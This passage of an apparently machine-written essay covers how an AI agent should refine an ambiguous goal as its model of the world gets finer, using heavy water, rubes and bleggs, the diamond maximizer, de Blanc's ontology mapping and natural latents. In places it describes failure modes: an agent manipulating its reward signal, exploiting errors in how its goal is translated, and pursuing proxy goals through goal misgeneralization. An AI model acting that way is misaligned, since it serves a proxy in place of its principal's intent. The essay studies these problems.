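# How an agent should refine a goal that many different world-states satisfy

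## When many world-states fit one goal

Goal refinement is the task of making a general goal definite enough to act on. Many different arrangements of the world, or world-states, satisfy a goal such as "make water" or "make people happy", and the person who gave the instruction may value some of them highly and dislike others. The task is an old one outside computing. Contract lawyers face it when something happens that an agreement does not mention, and philosophers face it in choices between goods that cannot be measured on a common scale. It has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence because people now give short instructions to agents, programs that plan and carry out long series of steps on their own, and the agent has to settle whatever the instruction left open.

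### The water example

In *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2023), predicted that a system far beyond human ability would resolve its internal tensions and orient itself around one particular goal. A commenter, PabloAMC, doubted this, writing that humans seem to stay unsure about their goals and that several concrete goals can match one high-level description, which leaves the system to work out what the description stood for.

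Rob Bensinger, another commenter, answered with the example of an AI system that starts out trying to make lots of watery-looking stuff. It later learns that the hydrogen in such stuff can be protium, the common light form, or deuterium, which has an extra neutron and about twice the mass. People rarely need the distinction, because ordinary sea water has only about 156 deuterium atoms per million hydrogen atoms. But heavy water, which is made with deuterium, lets a nuclear reactor run on natural uranium, and it kills an animal if it replaces more than about half the water in its body.

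Bensinger described three ways the system might end up. One part of it might treat protium as essential to "real water" while another part treats deuterium as essential, so that the system spends much of its resources making one kind and then undoing the work. It might instead reflect on its values, conclude that it cares about heavy water, and make only that. Or similar reflection might lead it to put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light. Bensinger read Soares as predicting only that very capable systems stop looking like the first, conflicted system. Whether a divided agent does stop being divided is a question about stability.

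PabloAMC replied that the split case was the relevant one, but that the split should be understood as the agent's uncertainty about which world-state it should prefer. Such an agent may avoid an irreversible act that would gain a little if protium is right but lose a lot if deuterium is. It may also hold back because it expects to learn more about what the goal was supposed to mean.

None of Bensinger's three outcomes involves the person who wanted the water. In each, the system either settles the question on its own or fails to settle it. In their last comment, PabloAMC remarked that a goal may refer to what some human wanted to represent, and gave harder examples than water, asking whether a person with a high level of dopamine is happier and whether a larger human brain could be happier.

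### The terms

A *coarse goal*, such as "fill the tanks with water", is stated in general categories, so many concrete world-states satisfy it. A *finer model* is a description of the world that separates states an earlier description treated as one. For example, after the discovery of deuterium, a tank of light water and a tank of heavy water no longer count as the same. A *candidate refinement* is a way of valuing the finer states that agrees with the coarse goal wherever that goal was clear. "Only light water counts" and "only heavy water counts" are both candidates, since both rule out sand and oil, as the original goal clearly did.

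The number of serious candidates varies by concept. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observed that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor. Energy after relativity is not quite the same concept as energy before it, but clearly descends from it. Temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the feeling of hot and cold. Armstrong says a goal has "splintered" when its natural candidates disagree in this way.

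The *principal* is the person or group whose goal the agent should serve. The term comes from economics and law, where a principal engages an agent to act on the principal's behalf. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies both terms to AI and treats the reward function, the rule that scores a system's behavior, as the contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and in practice nobody can write one. The paper's example is a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties hardly intended delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they did not foresee an event, or because covering every event would cost more than it is worth. They also leave gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate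 or let a court fill them in when more is known.

An agent can have several principals. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution*, which discusses the document that guides the company's AI model Claude, names Anthropic, the operators who build on Anthropic's interface, and the end users as Claude's principals. One principal might mean light water and another heavy water. To keep the water example simple, what follows assumes a single principal.

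### Utility and probability

An agent unsure what its principal meant has to choose under uncertainty, and the usual theory of such choices is expected utility theory. It has three ingredients. *Acts* are what the agent can do. *States* are facts outside its control that affect the result. (These are not the world-states of the opening paragraph, which in this vocabulary are *outcomes*, the results of an act in a given state.) Each outcome gets a number, its *utility*, which measures how good or how preferred it is, and each state gets a probability. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability given that act:

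EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker is dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has a utility of 5. Without it, the utility is 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so under the theory the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. The agent therefore needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how they rank.

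In the water problem the unknown state is the principal's meaning. Write p for the probability that the principal meant light water. Then each act has the expected utility

p × (its utility if light is right) + (1 − p) × (its utility if heavy is right)

Bensinger noticed that a formula like this can be read in two ways. The number p may express the agent's doubt about which water is the right one, or it may be a fixed weight in a goal that gives some credit to each kind and about which the agent has no doubt. Both agents compute the same sum and make the same choice, and Bensinger suggested that the distinction may turn out to be somewhat arbitrary. That seems right for a single choice with no chance to learn anything, but the distinction matters once the agent can ask the principal which water is right. Only an agent that treats p as a probability has a reason to ask, because the answer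 could move p to 0 or 1.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

Whether there is anything to ask about depends on the principal. The ambiguity may be *harmless*, because the difference between the finer states does not matter; *unstated*, because the principal has a view but did not express it; or *unsettled*, because no one has a view.

Harmless ambiguity is common. In Armstrong's example, a car painted a new color is still a car. An agent that stopped over every such difference would never finish anything, so it needs some way of telling which differences matter. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this by removing details from well-specified tasks and running AI agents on the shortened instructions several times. They called a gap outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the runs ended differently, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded anyway.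 Of 233 shortened versions of tasks set in a simulated software company, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. These are not the rates for instructions in general, because the method favored details that a language model had judged important and hard to guess. A "benign" gap may also not be harmless in the sense used here, since an agent may succeed by correctly guessing something that mattered. The remaining 18 had become complete instructions for a different task, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the ages and becomes a request for all users. The wording of a coarse goal may therefore give no sign that anything is missing.

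"List top customers", another example from Pu and colleagues, is normally a case of unstated ambiguity. It could mean top by revenue or by number of purchases, and the manager who asked probably knows which. The gardener who has never heard of deuterium can also be counted here. The gardener has no opinion about isotopes but wants living plants, and heavy water stops plants growing, so the answer follows from something the gardener already cares about. In both cases, more information can settle the question because there is a fact about the principal for the agent to discover.

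Watching the principal may not supply that information. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese in a maze. The mouse may want that particular cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it may or may not still go if it could only eat the cheese later. The observed run fits all of these possibilities. In general, behavior that satisfies a goal with n conditions may also satisfy one with n + 1. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure at all, which the mouse example alone can't support. The weaker claim that the same behavior can fit several goals is enough here. Years of watching someone fill tanks from an ordinary tap would not reveal what that person thinks of heavy water. The agent needs evidence from a case that satisfies some of the candidate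 refinements but not others.

Armstrong's essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable and manipulable* illustrates unsettled ambiguity with an American opinion survey from 1950. Asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When the questions were asked in the opposite order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the order of the questions determined the answer about communist journalists for at least 37% of respondents. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask what these people's true values were. They had some attachment to a free press and some to their country, and the first question made one of the two more prominent.

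Another possible explanation for the figures is that many respondents already had an unstated belief in treating both sides alike and only needed a reminder. For anyone without that belief, a further question creates a preference, and an agent that treated the answer as a preexisting preference would be recording an effect of its own wording.

This is why Armstrong separates preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. More feedback can supply missing detail. An underdefined preference needs a method for resolving it, and whoever resolves it has to know that feedback will not be enough. Armstrong argues that there will be several safe methods, so "choices will need to be made", and those choices involve value judgments. For example, when asked whether the things people do when drunk reveal their true values, Armstrong asks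 in return whether you want them to. Someone has to decide whether to accommodate the drunken values, and that person should probably be sober.

Harmless and unsettled ambiguity are easy to confuse because the principal expresses no preference in either case. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the standard way to tell them apart, the small improvement test. Suppose the principal prefers neither the light water nor the heavy, and the light option is then improved slightly, say with a spare tank. If the two were equally good before, the principal must now prefer the light option. If the principal still has no preference, the options were never equal, and Wang calls them incommensurable. The textbook case is Sartre's student, who is torn between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother, and would still be torn if he could contribute slightly more to the war.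 Records of past choices cannot replace the test, because different reasons for a choice can leave the same record. Someone who went to Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have begun with no preference and formed one by deliberating.

A minority of philosophers deny that unsettled cases exist. They hold that hard choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. If they are right, every seemingly unsettled question has a hidden answer, and the remedy is always more information, however difficult to get. Wang rejects this view without arguing against it, and points out that the student's choice would stay hard even with a perfect forecast of both futures. Wang's view seems to describe the student better, but it less obviously fits a survey respondent who has thought about the subject for a few seconds.

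### A payoff table for the water case

Invented numbers make it possible to compare different ways of handling the water problem. The agent can choose among four acts, and it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the principal having meant light water.

| Act | Principal meant light (probability 0.8) | Principal meant heavy (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Make all light water | 10 | −2 |
| Make all heavy water | −5 | 4 |
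| Make a mixture | 6 | 3 |
| Make nothing | 0 | 0 |

Each column is one candidate refinement. The negative entries represent cases where the wrong water is worse than none, such as heavy water delivered to a greenhouse full of plants. In both columns, the mixture is worth more than the average of the two pure options. Diminishing returns would have this effect, because the first tank of the right water would be worth more than the last.

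The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that the columns share a scale, so that a 4 on the right is worth as much as a 4 on the left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty in comparing people, where nothing guarantees that 10 units of utility for Alice equal 10 for Bob, and the same difficulty can arise between rival readings of one person's goal. The second assumption is that the principal meant one thing or the other, which makes this a table for unstated ambiguity. If the principal had never formed a view, and no view followed from anything else the principal wanted, 0.8 would not be the probability of anything. Someone could still write 0.8 at the head of the column, but it would be a decision about how much light water should count.

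## Carrying a goal over to a finer model of the world

The payoff table has separate columns for light and heavy water, so an agent that had never heard of deuterium could not have drawn it up. Its goal is defined in terms of water, and its model of the world doesn't distinguish between types of water. When the agent learns about isotopes, it has to work out what the old goal implies for states that the old model could not describe.

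This situation is usually called an ontological crisis, where an *ontology* is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. As Pärnpuu (2016) explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, people go through something similar. A devout Christian who stops believing in God may still want to help the poor, but she needs a new basis for the goal. A program can fail more abruptly. For example, a robot that collects spare change around a house might have a goal that is a function of coins, rooms and furniture. If someone replaces its model with one that contains only particles, the function receives input it cannot process and the robot crashes. A crash is at least easy to notice, so it is worse if the robot keeps running with a changed goal.

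### Models, refinements and refactored rewards

Armstrong has worked out a formal version of the problem, in which a model has three parts, M = (F, E, Q).

- F is the set of *features*, the properties the model can describe. For an ideal gas these are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance.
- E is the set of *environments*, the combinations of feature values for which the model works. The ideal gas law works in rooms and tubes near standard temperature and pressure, so E leaves out extreme conditions.
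- Q gives probabilities. Q(E1 | E2) is the probability that the environment belongs to the set E1, given that it belongs to the set E2.

Q(E1 | E2) need not have a value for every pair of sets E1 and E2. *Technical model refinement formalism*, Armstrong's more mathematical treatment, considers whether someone who knows only the volume of a gas can deduce its pressure. Deducing it requires a prior probability for the gas's other features, and many models don't have one. The general definition therefore lists the pairs for which Q is defined.

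A *refinement* is a second model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) that covers everything the first one covered and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. For example, the van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by accounting for, among other things, the space that molecules take up, which differs from gas to gas. A liter of nitrogen and a liter of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure were a single environment in the old model and are two in the new one. A map q sends finer environments to coarser ones. In this case, q discards the identity of the gas. Every environment in E must have at least one finer environment that q sends to it, but some finer environments, such as those at extreme pressures, may have no counterpart in E.

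Now suppose the agent has a reward function R on the coarse model. Armstrong calls a reward R* on the finer model a *refactoring* of R if

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every finer environment e* to which q applies. In words, the agent looks up which coarse environment e* used to count as and gives it the same reward. If R gives one point for keeping the gas in a room at one atmosphere, R* gives one point for a room full of nitrogen and one point for a room full of air. Nobody could breathe in the nitrogen, but the coarse reward had no way to mention that.

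So wherever q applies, the equation ensures that new distinctions make no difference to reward. The agent has a choice only about finer environments that q does not cover. In the water example, whether it has a choice about heavy water depends on how broadly E is defined. If E includes any tank of watery liquid, the equation gives heavy water the same reward as ordinary water, and the agent has no choice to make. If E includes only the tanks people had in mind when they set the goal, which held ordinary water, then the equation does not fix the value of a tank of pure heavy water, and the agent can consider rival refinements.

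### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong borrows another example from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. The coarse model includes only color and texture, and its reward function counts red objects. The finer model adds shape and glow.

In a bin with three rubes and five bleggs, counting red objects gives 3, and so does counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects. Any weighted sum of the four counts also gives 3 if the weights add up to 1, even an odd one with weight 1 on cubes, ½ on smooth objects, ½ on dark ones and −1 on red. All of these are refactorings of the original reward, and they assign the same value to every object in the bin, so the goal has not splintered. Adding detail does not by itself splinter a goal. If a finer model distinguished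 more colors and some rubes turned out to be reddish purple, the agent could count the red and reddish-purple objects together.

Then someone adds a furry rube, a dark red cube covered in fur. There are now four red objects, four cubes and four dark objects, but still only three smooth ones. Each weighted sum equals 4 minus its weight on smoothness, and the perverse sum equals 3.5. The refactorings now give different values, and the original reward doesn't determine which one to use.

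This test is too sensitive. Suppose the new object is an ordinary rube. "Count the red objects" is still a refactoring, but so is "count the red objects except that one", since the two rewards agree on everything that was in the bin before. By this standard, any new object splits any goal, and so does letting a few more seconds pass. Nelson Goodman's invented color "grue" raises the same difficulty in philosophy, since it fits every green emerald examined so far but implies that later ones will be blue.

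Armstrong therefore admits only *natural* refactorings, which approximately match R(q(e*)) and have a simple definition in terms of features that are themselves simple. A refinement splinters a reward when it allows two natural refactorings that differ by more than some tolerance. Armstrong concedes that much depends on what "simple" and "approximately" mean, and suggests measuring degrees of naturalness and splintering rather than giving a yes or no. Naturalness also depends on the choice of features. A reward that is simple in terms of temperature may be complicated in terms of the distance from standard temperature, and vice versa. An agent that uses odd features could therefore find odd refactorings natural. It might also reject what the principal actually meant as too complicated, since human preferences often are.

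In later work with Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong distinguishes *model splintering*, in which the features of one model break down in another, from *value splintering*, in which a goal becomes invalid as a result. For example, the Newtonian concept of total rest mass breaks down in special relativity, but a gardener's goal of keeping the plants alive remains valid. An agent that checked only for broken concepts would flag many differences that don't affect its goal.

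### How small steps can hide a split

A sequence of refinements can give a goal a definite meaning that it did not originally have. Suppose an agent learns its goal in a training environment where red objects are always cubes and blue objects are always eggs. Outside training, color and shape are independent. The agent's model at first includes only color, and its reward is the number of red objects.

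The agent moves into the wider world while still describing things only by color. The natural way to extend its reward is to keep counting red objects, since it has no other feature to count. When it later learns to see shapes, it already has a reward for red objects in a world where many red objects are not cubes, so the natural refactoring is again to count red objects. The agent therefore finds only one natural candidate at each step.

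If the agent goes directly from the training environment to the full model, it does find two interpretations of the reward. In training every red object was a cube, so the reward may have been for redness or for cubes. The small steps lost this information, because the agent settled on color before it could notice shape. Armstrong advises comparing each new model with a model of the training environment, not with the previous refactoring.

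Suppose an agent learns to fill tanks with water from a tap, then starts work at a plant that also stocks heavy water. Its model doesn't yet include isotopes, so it treats both liquids as water. When it later learns about deuterium, its current goal already covers both liquids, and it sees no ambiguity to resolve. A comparison with the original tanks would show that they all held watery liquid and that this liquid was almost entirely light water. The goal could therefore be to fill tanks with any watery liquid or only with light water.

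The direct comparison can even reveal splits along features that nobody observed during training. An agent may learn only after leaving the training environment that the objects contain vanadium or palladium. If it can infer that all the training rubes contained palladium, and it meets rubes that contain vanadium, it knows that its goal has two natural continuations. But it needs a record of the training environment or a way to reconstruct it.

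### When there is no obvious map

The gas and blegg examples come with a map q that only discards information. Pärnpuu sorts harder changes of model by how the old concepts relate to the new. In the easiest cases, a *bridge law* identifies a thing in one theory with a thing in the other, such as a water molecule with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Cases are harder when one coarse category corresponds to many finer ones, as pain may correspond to different brain states in a human and a chimpanzee. In the hardest cases, a new theory replaces the old concepts altogether. Here Pärnpuu draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that no logical relation connects the concepts of one general physical theory with those of its successor.

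This order ranks cases by how hard it is to recognize the old thing in the new model. Deciding what that thing is worth is a separate problem. For example, an agent can easily recognize light and heavy water as two forms of water, but it still has to find out whether the principal wants both.

Yudkowsky's *diamond maximizer* is a thought experiment about what happens if an agent cannot find the object of its goal in its new model of the world. The task is to specify a program, with unlimited computing power, that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is an attractive choice because, unlike human happiness, it seems to have an exact definition, carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares explains that the purpose was to draw researchers' attention to building a mind cleanly around one goal, and thinks that proposals for training an AI to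 care a little about diamonds in some contexts do little to explain how to do that.

Suppose an agent's programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis the agent can consider describes a universe of indivisible atoms, each with a type, and type 6 is carbon. Its utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person would readily conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. But this agent has no hypothesis that contains nuclei, so its simplest explanation of the data is an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. According to Pärnpuu, Yudkowsky thought such an agent would probably treat the subatomic particles as an illusion and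 try to make diamonds in other possible worlds.

Allowing the agent to believe in quantum physics does not help if its utility function still recognizes only basic carbon. Suppose it gives the quantum universe a probability of 0.999999 and an atomic universe with a simulating computer the remaining 0.000001. It can build a factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of diamond if the world is quantum, or it can try to influence whatever lies outside the supposed computer, which would produce an expected 1 tonne of basic-carbon diamond if the world is atomic. The diamonds from the factory consist of nuclei and electrons, so they score zero:

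EU(factory) = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0

EU(influence) = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001

The agent gives up the factory. It would do the same if it considered the atomic universe a million times less probable, since the expected utility of every act would shrink by the same factor. The agent's beliefs about physics are correct, but it acts as if it lived in a world it considers almost impossible. An observer could not tell from its behavior whether it believed only in atomic universes or cared only about them.

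The trouble comes from giving every quantum world the same utility by default. With a map q from quantum states to atomic ones, R(q(e*)) would count ordinary diamonds as diamonds, though borderline cases such as carbon-14 would remain unresolved. An agent may need such a map long before it discovers new physics, because switching to a more efficient representation of diamonds in its model could also leave the old utility function with nothing to count.

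### De Blanc's procedure

If nobody supplies the map, the agent might construct one by comparing the two models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposes a procedure for models with a finite number of hidden states. In such a model, a matrix T^x contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A contains the probabilities of each observation in each state. The old model has matrices T₀^x and A₀, and the new one has T₁^x and A₁.

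The procedure looks for a translation φ from new states to old ones and a return translation φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. Both can be uncertain, so that φ may send a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with 0.3. De Blanc wants the translations to satisfy two requirements as nearly as possible:

- Either model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of action x there and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀^xφ should be close to T₁^x, and φT₁^xφ⁻¹ close to T₀^x.
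- Both models lead the agent to expect the same observations. A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

The program measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It adds up the divergences and adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ in small steps until the total stops falling. The new utility of a state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by φ.

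De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and it can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. In the best of ten runs, each new end cell mapped to the matching old one. The second and fourth new cells mapped to the second and third old ones, and the middle cell mapped to each of those with a probability of about one half. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still wants to stand at the right end, as hoped.

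The translation is less accurate in the middle than this suggests. In the five-cell model, a step right from the middle cell always leads to the fourth cell. With the published numbers, translating into the four-cell model, moving right and translating back gives the fourth cell a probability of only 0.36, the right end 0.50 and the middle cell 0.14. The goal is still preserved because it concerns an end cell, where the observations are unambiguous.

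A goal that depends on the middle cells comes out slightly distorted. If the old utilities were 0, 1, 2 and 3, rising with each step to the right, the new ones would be 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so the steps would no longer be equal. One critic compared this to the jagged edges of a digital image and gave a starker example, a line of ten positions that turns out to have a hundred. If each new position takes the value of the old one that contained it, utility becomes a staircase, and the agent gains nothing by moving nine steps within a block of ten. The uncertain translations in de Blanc's method can smooth out some of this. The critic preferred to choose the most plausible utility function overall, such as the smoothest or simplest, and to require only that the average over the finer states in each block equal the old value.

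That requirement is weaker than R*(e*) = R(q(e*)), and the difference is large for the water problem. Suppose a tank of water used to be worth 10, and the average weights each kind of tank by how common it is. Suppose also that 156 tanks in a million hold heavy water, a ratio borrowed from the atoms in sea water. Even if a heavy tank is worth −1,000, the average is still 10 if a light tank is worth about 10.16. The agent can therefore infer a good deal about the value of light water from past experience with water, but almost nothing about the value of heavy water.

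De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It is also limited here because it always produces a single utility function. Suppose the old model has only fresh water and brine, and the agent discovers a liquid that looks and tastes fresh but stops plants growing, as brine does. The Kullback–Leibler measure heavily penalizes any translation that rules out something that actually happens, so the program would map the new liquid partly to fresh water and partly to brine, and give it a value in between. The result would not show that the liquid could have been classed as either, or that the principal might have had a view on which. The program did find several local optima in the corridor case, and an agent could treat near-ties between good translations as a warning. But the procedure compares only the structure of the two models, so at best it can identify how the new states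 behave.

### Concepts that survive translation

Some concepts may be guaranteed to have a counterpart in any good later model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when this happens. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with their own hidden variable, called a *latent*. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers. All she knows about Bob's latent is that it accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂.

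She has the guarantee if and only if her latent meets both of these conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so that it explains everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: either of X₁ and X₂ alone is enough to determine the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. An observer can measure the temperature from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, so it satisfies redundancy. Once the observer knows the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the other, so it also satisfies mediation.

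Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so it must carry everything they share. Alice's latent can be recovered from either part, so it belongs to what they share, and Bob's latent must therefore determine it. This redundancy condition, that Alice's latent can be recovered from either part alone, is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂ itself, since each trivially accounts for the connection between the two. A guarantee that covers every choice Bob might make must cover these, so Alice's latent must follow from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

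The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the majority side in each. The two majorities nearly always agree. On average, someone who has seen one batch has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, someone who knows the exact bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority. Her coarse concept, "mostly heads", therefore carries over almost perfectly to a finer model that contains the bias.

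If Alice is the agent before it learns some new physics and Bob is the same agent afterwards, the theorem gives a condition under which the agent's old concepts still refer to something. But natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. The heights of a parent and a child are correlated, but no such quantity accounts for the correlation. Concepts that people use mainly to express what they value, such as autonomy, may also fail the conditions, since people did not form them to make predictions.

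For the water problem, let X₁ and X₂ be the microscopic states of two halves of a well-stirred tank. Either half is enough to establish that the tank holds water, so any latent that accounts for the connection between the halves will determine whether the tank holds water. But the halves also share a ratio of deuterium to protium. Someone who knew only that the tank held water could still learn about one half by testing the other, so "water" does not mediate between the halves, and the natural latent has to include the ratio. The theorem therefore ensures that the agent can find water in its finer model and that it will also find the ratio, but it does not determine which of them the principal's goal was about.

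### Leaving the goal in the coarse description

On another view, the utility function should stay defined over the coarse description, and finer models should serve only to predict what happens in coarse terms, so all this translation is unnecessary. A person who learns that apples are made of atoms can go on liking apples without forming new preferences about atoms. If they learn from physics that a certain apple is poisonous, they avoid it because they already preferred to stay alive.

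A formal version appears in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), although the paper has a different purpose. It represents a human's ontology as a function λ, which gives the degree λ(ξ, ω) to which a feature ω is present in a course of events ξ. The human assigns each feature a fixed value R(ω), and the value of the course of events is

G(ξ) = sum over features of λ(ξ, ω) × R(ω)

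A better model of the world could then change the agent's predictions about ξ without any change to R.

This works well for the gardener, whose wish for living plants already determines which water to use, and for a reactor operator who needs heavy water. In both cases, the difference between the two waters matters because of its effects, which the coarse goal already includes.

The result is different if the principal said only "fill the tanks with water" and the agent's coarse description stops at the tanks. Suppose a full tank of water is worth 10. To score a tank of heavy water, the agent has to decide how far the feature "water" is present in it. The tank is worth 10 if the answer is 1, 5 if it is ½, and nothing if it is 0. R is the same in all three cases, so λ now determines what counts as water. Supporters of the view can reply that human concepts have fuzzy boundaries and that λ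 should reproduce them, but the principal's concept of water may have no boundary in cases the principal has never thought about.

The view still has an advantage over the diamond maximizer, because it treats a coarse state as a summary of whatever lies beneath it. The diamond maximizer's goal required carbon to be a basic ingredient of the universe, whereas a coarse description can mention carbon without assuming that. The approach is also a good first step in practice, since an agent can settle many unstated ambiguities by following the consequences to something the principal is known to care about. But it depends on a coarse description that includes everything important, and a short instruction seldom provides one. People may also value the same thing under incompatible descriptions, such as a forest as timber and as wild nature, and then there is no single coarse level at which to leave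 the goal.

An agent could avoid the problem by having a utility function over its own sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same however much its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people want an agent to change something in the world. The signal is only a proxy for that change, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal.

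### Noticing a split, and failing to

An agent that goes beyond the coarse description can notice in several ways that its goal no longer has one clear meaning. The utility function may return an error, or no translation between the old and new models may fit well. Two natural refactorings may disagree about a situation that could really arise. Two observers may also agree about every object in training without relying on any of the same features. One might recognize rubes by color and texture, and the other by shape and glow. Armstrong suggests checking human interpretations of an AI for this kind of hidden difference. If researchers think that a system recognizes pandas by a certain pattern of black and white hair, they can give it examples of that pattern for comparison rather than training, and the system can raise a flag when its concept differs from theirs.

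AIXI would not treat the change from classical to quantum physics as special. It constantly adjusts the probabilities of rival programs that might be producing its observations, and it would make this change in the same way. This is one of Armstrong's reasons for studying the step from one imperfect model to the next rather than the approach to an ideal one.

Critics object that no measure of uncertainty will catch every split. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may learn to go by color and then call a white cat a dog. The animals have changed, but the classifier uses the same features and its model is no finer, so a test for changes in the model would find none. Armstrong replied that similar remedies may apply whether the world or the model has changed. This is fair once someone has noticed the problem, but preventing it may require different measures in the two cases.

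An agent that searches for the outcome with the highest score will also tend to find outcomes that its translation scores too high by mistake. If it considers a million plans and the translation wrongly makes one terrible plan look excellent, it will choose that plan. A test that works on typical situations can therefore fail in the situations the agent brings about. The most dangerous failures may be hard to see from outside. In a classification by Armstrong that Pärnpuu reproduces, a completely scrambled utility function that the agent cannot influence carries a low danger. The maximal danger comes from one with a lot of noise added, because people would have difficulty detecting the change.

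Armstrong treats detection as a matter of degree and does not claim it can be perfect. In practice, an agent can use it to decide when to become more cautious or ask for help, which many cautious designs have no good way to do. The objection rules out relying on detection alone. If the agent at the plant with the heavy water has no concept of isotopes and no instrument to weigh what it pumps, it has no feature on which two readings of "water" could disagree, so it would fill the tanks without registering any doubt.

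## Finding the goals that fit the same training data

An agent with only one interpretation of its goal cannot notice that the goal has splintered, because it has no other interpretation to compare it with. *Concept extrapolation* extends a concept or goal from the situations where people defined it to new ones. The agent therefore first generates candidate interpretations and then chooses among them. If it learned its goal from examples, the candidates are the goals that fit those examples equally well.

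*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, which doesn't help identify patients who still need treatment. "Has a collapsed lung" and "has a drain" are both candidate refinements of what the labels meant.

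### Goal misgeneralization

A *proxy goal* is an unintended goal that calls for the same behavior as the intended one in training and for different behavior elsewhere. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a proxy. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a formal version. Let R be the intended reward, R′ another reward, and π_R the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes R. An agent with policy π misgeneralizes if there is some R′ for which

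- in the training environments, π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R
- in the test environments, π ≈ π_R′, but π is not close to π_R.

The definition does not specify how close is close enough. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out a similar gap in a 2022 definition, which required the agent to receive low reward in the new setting without defining "low".

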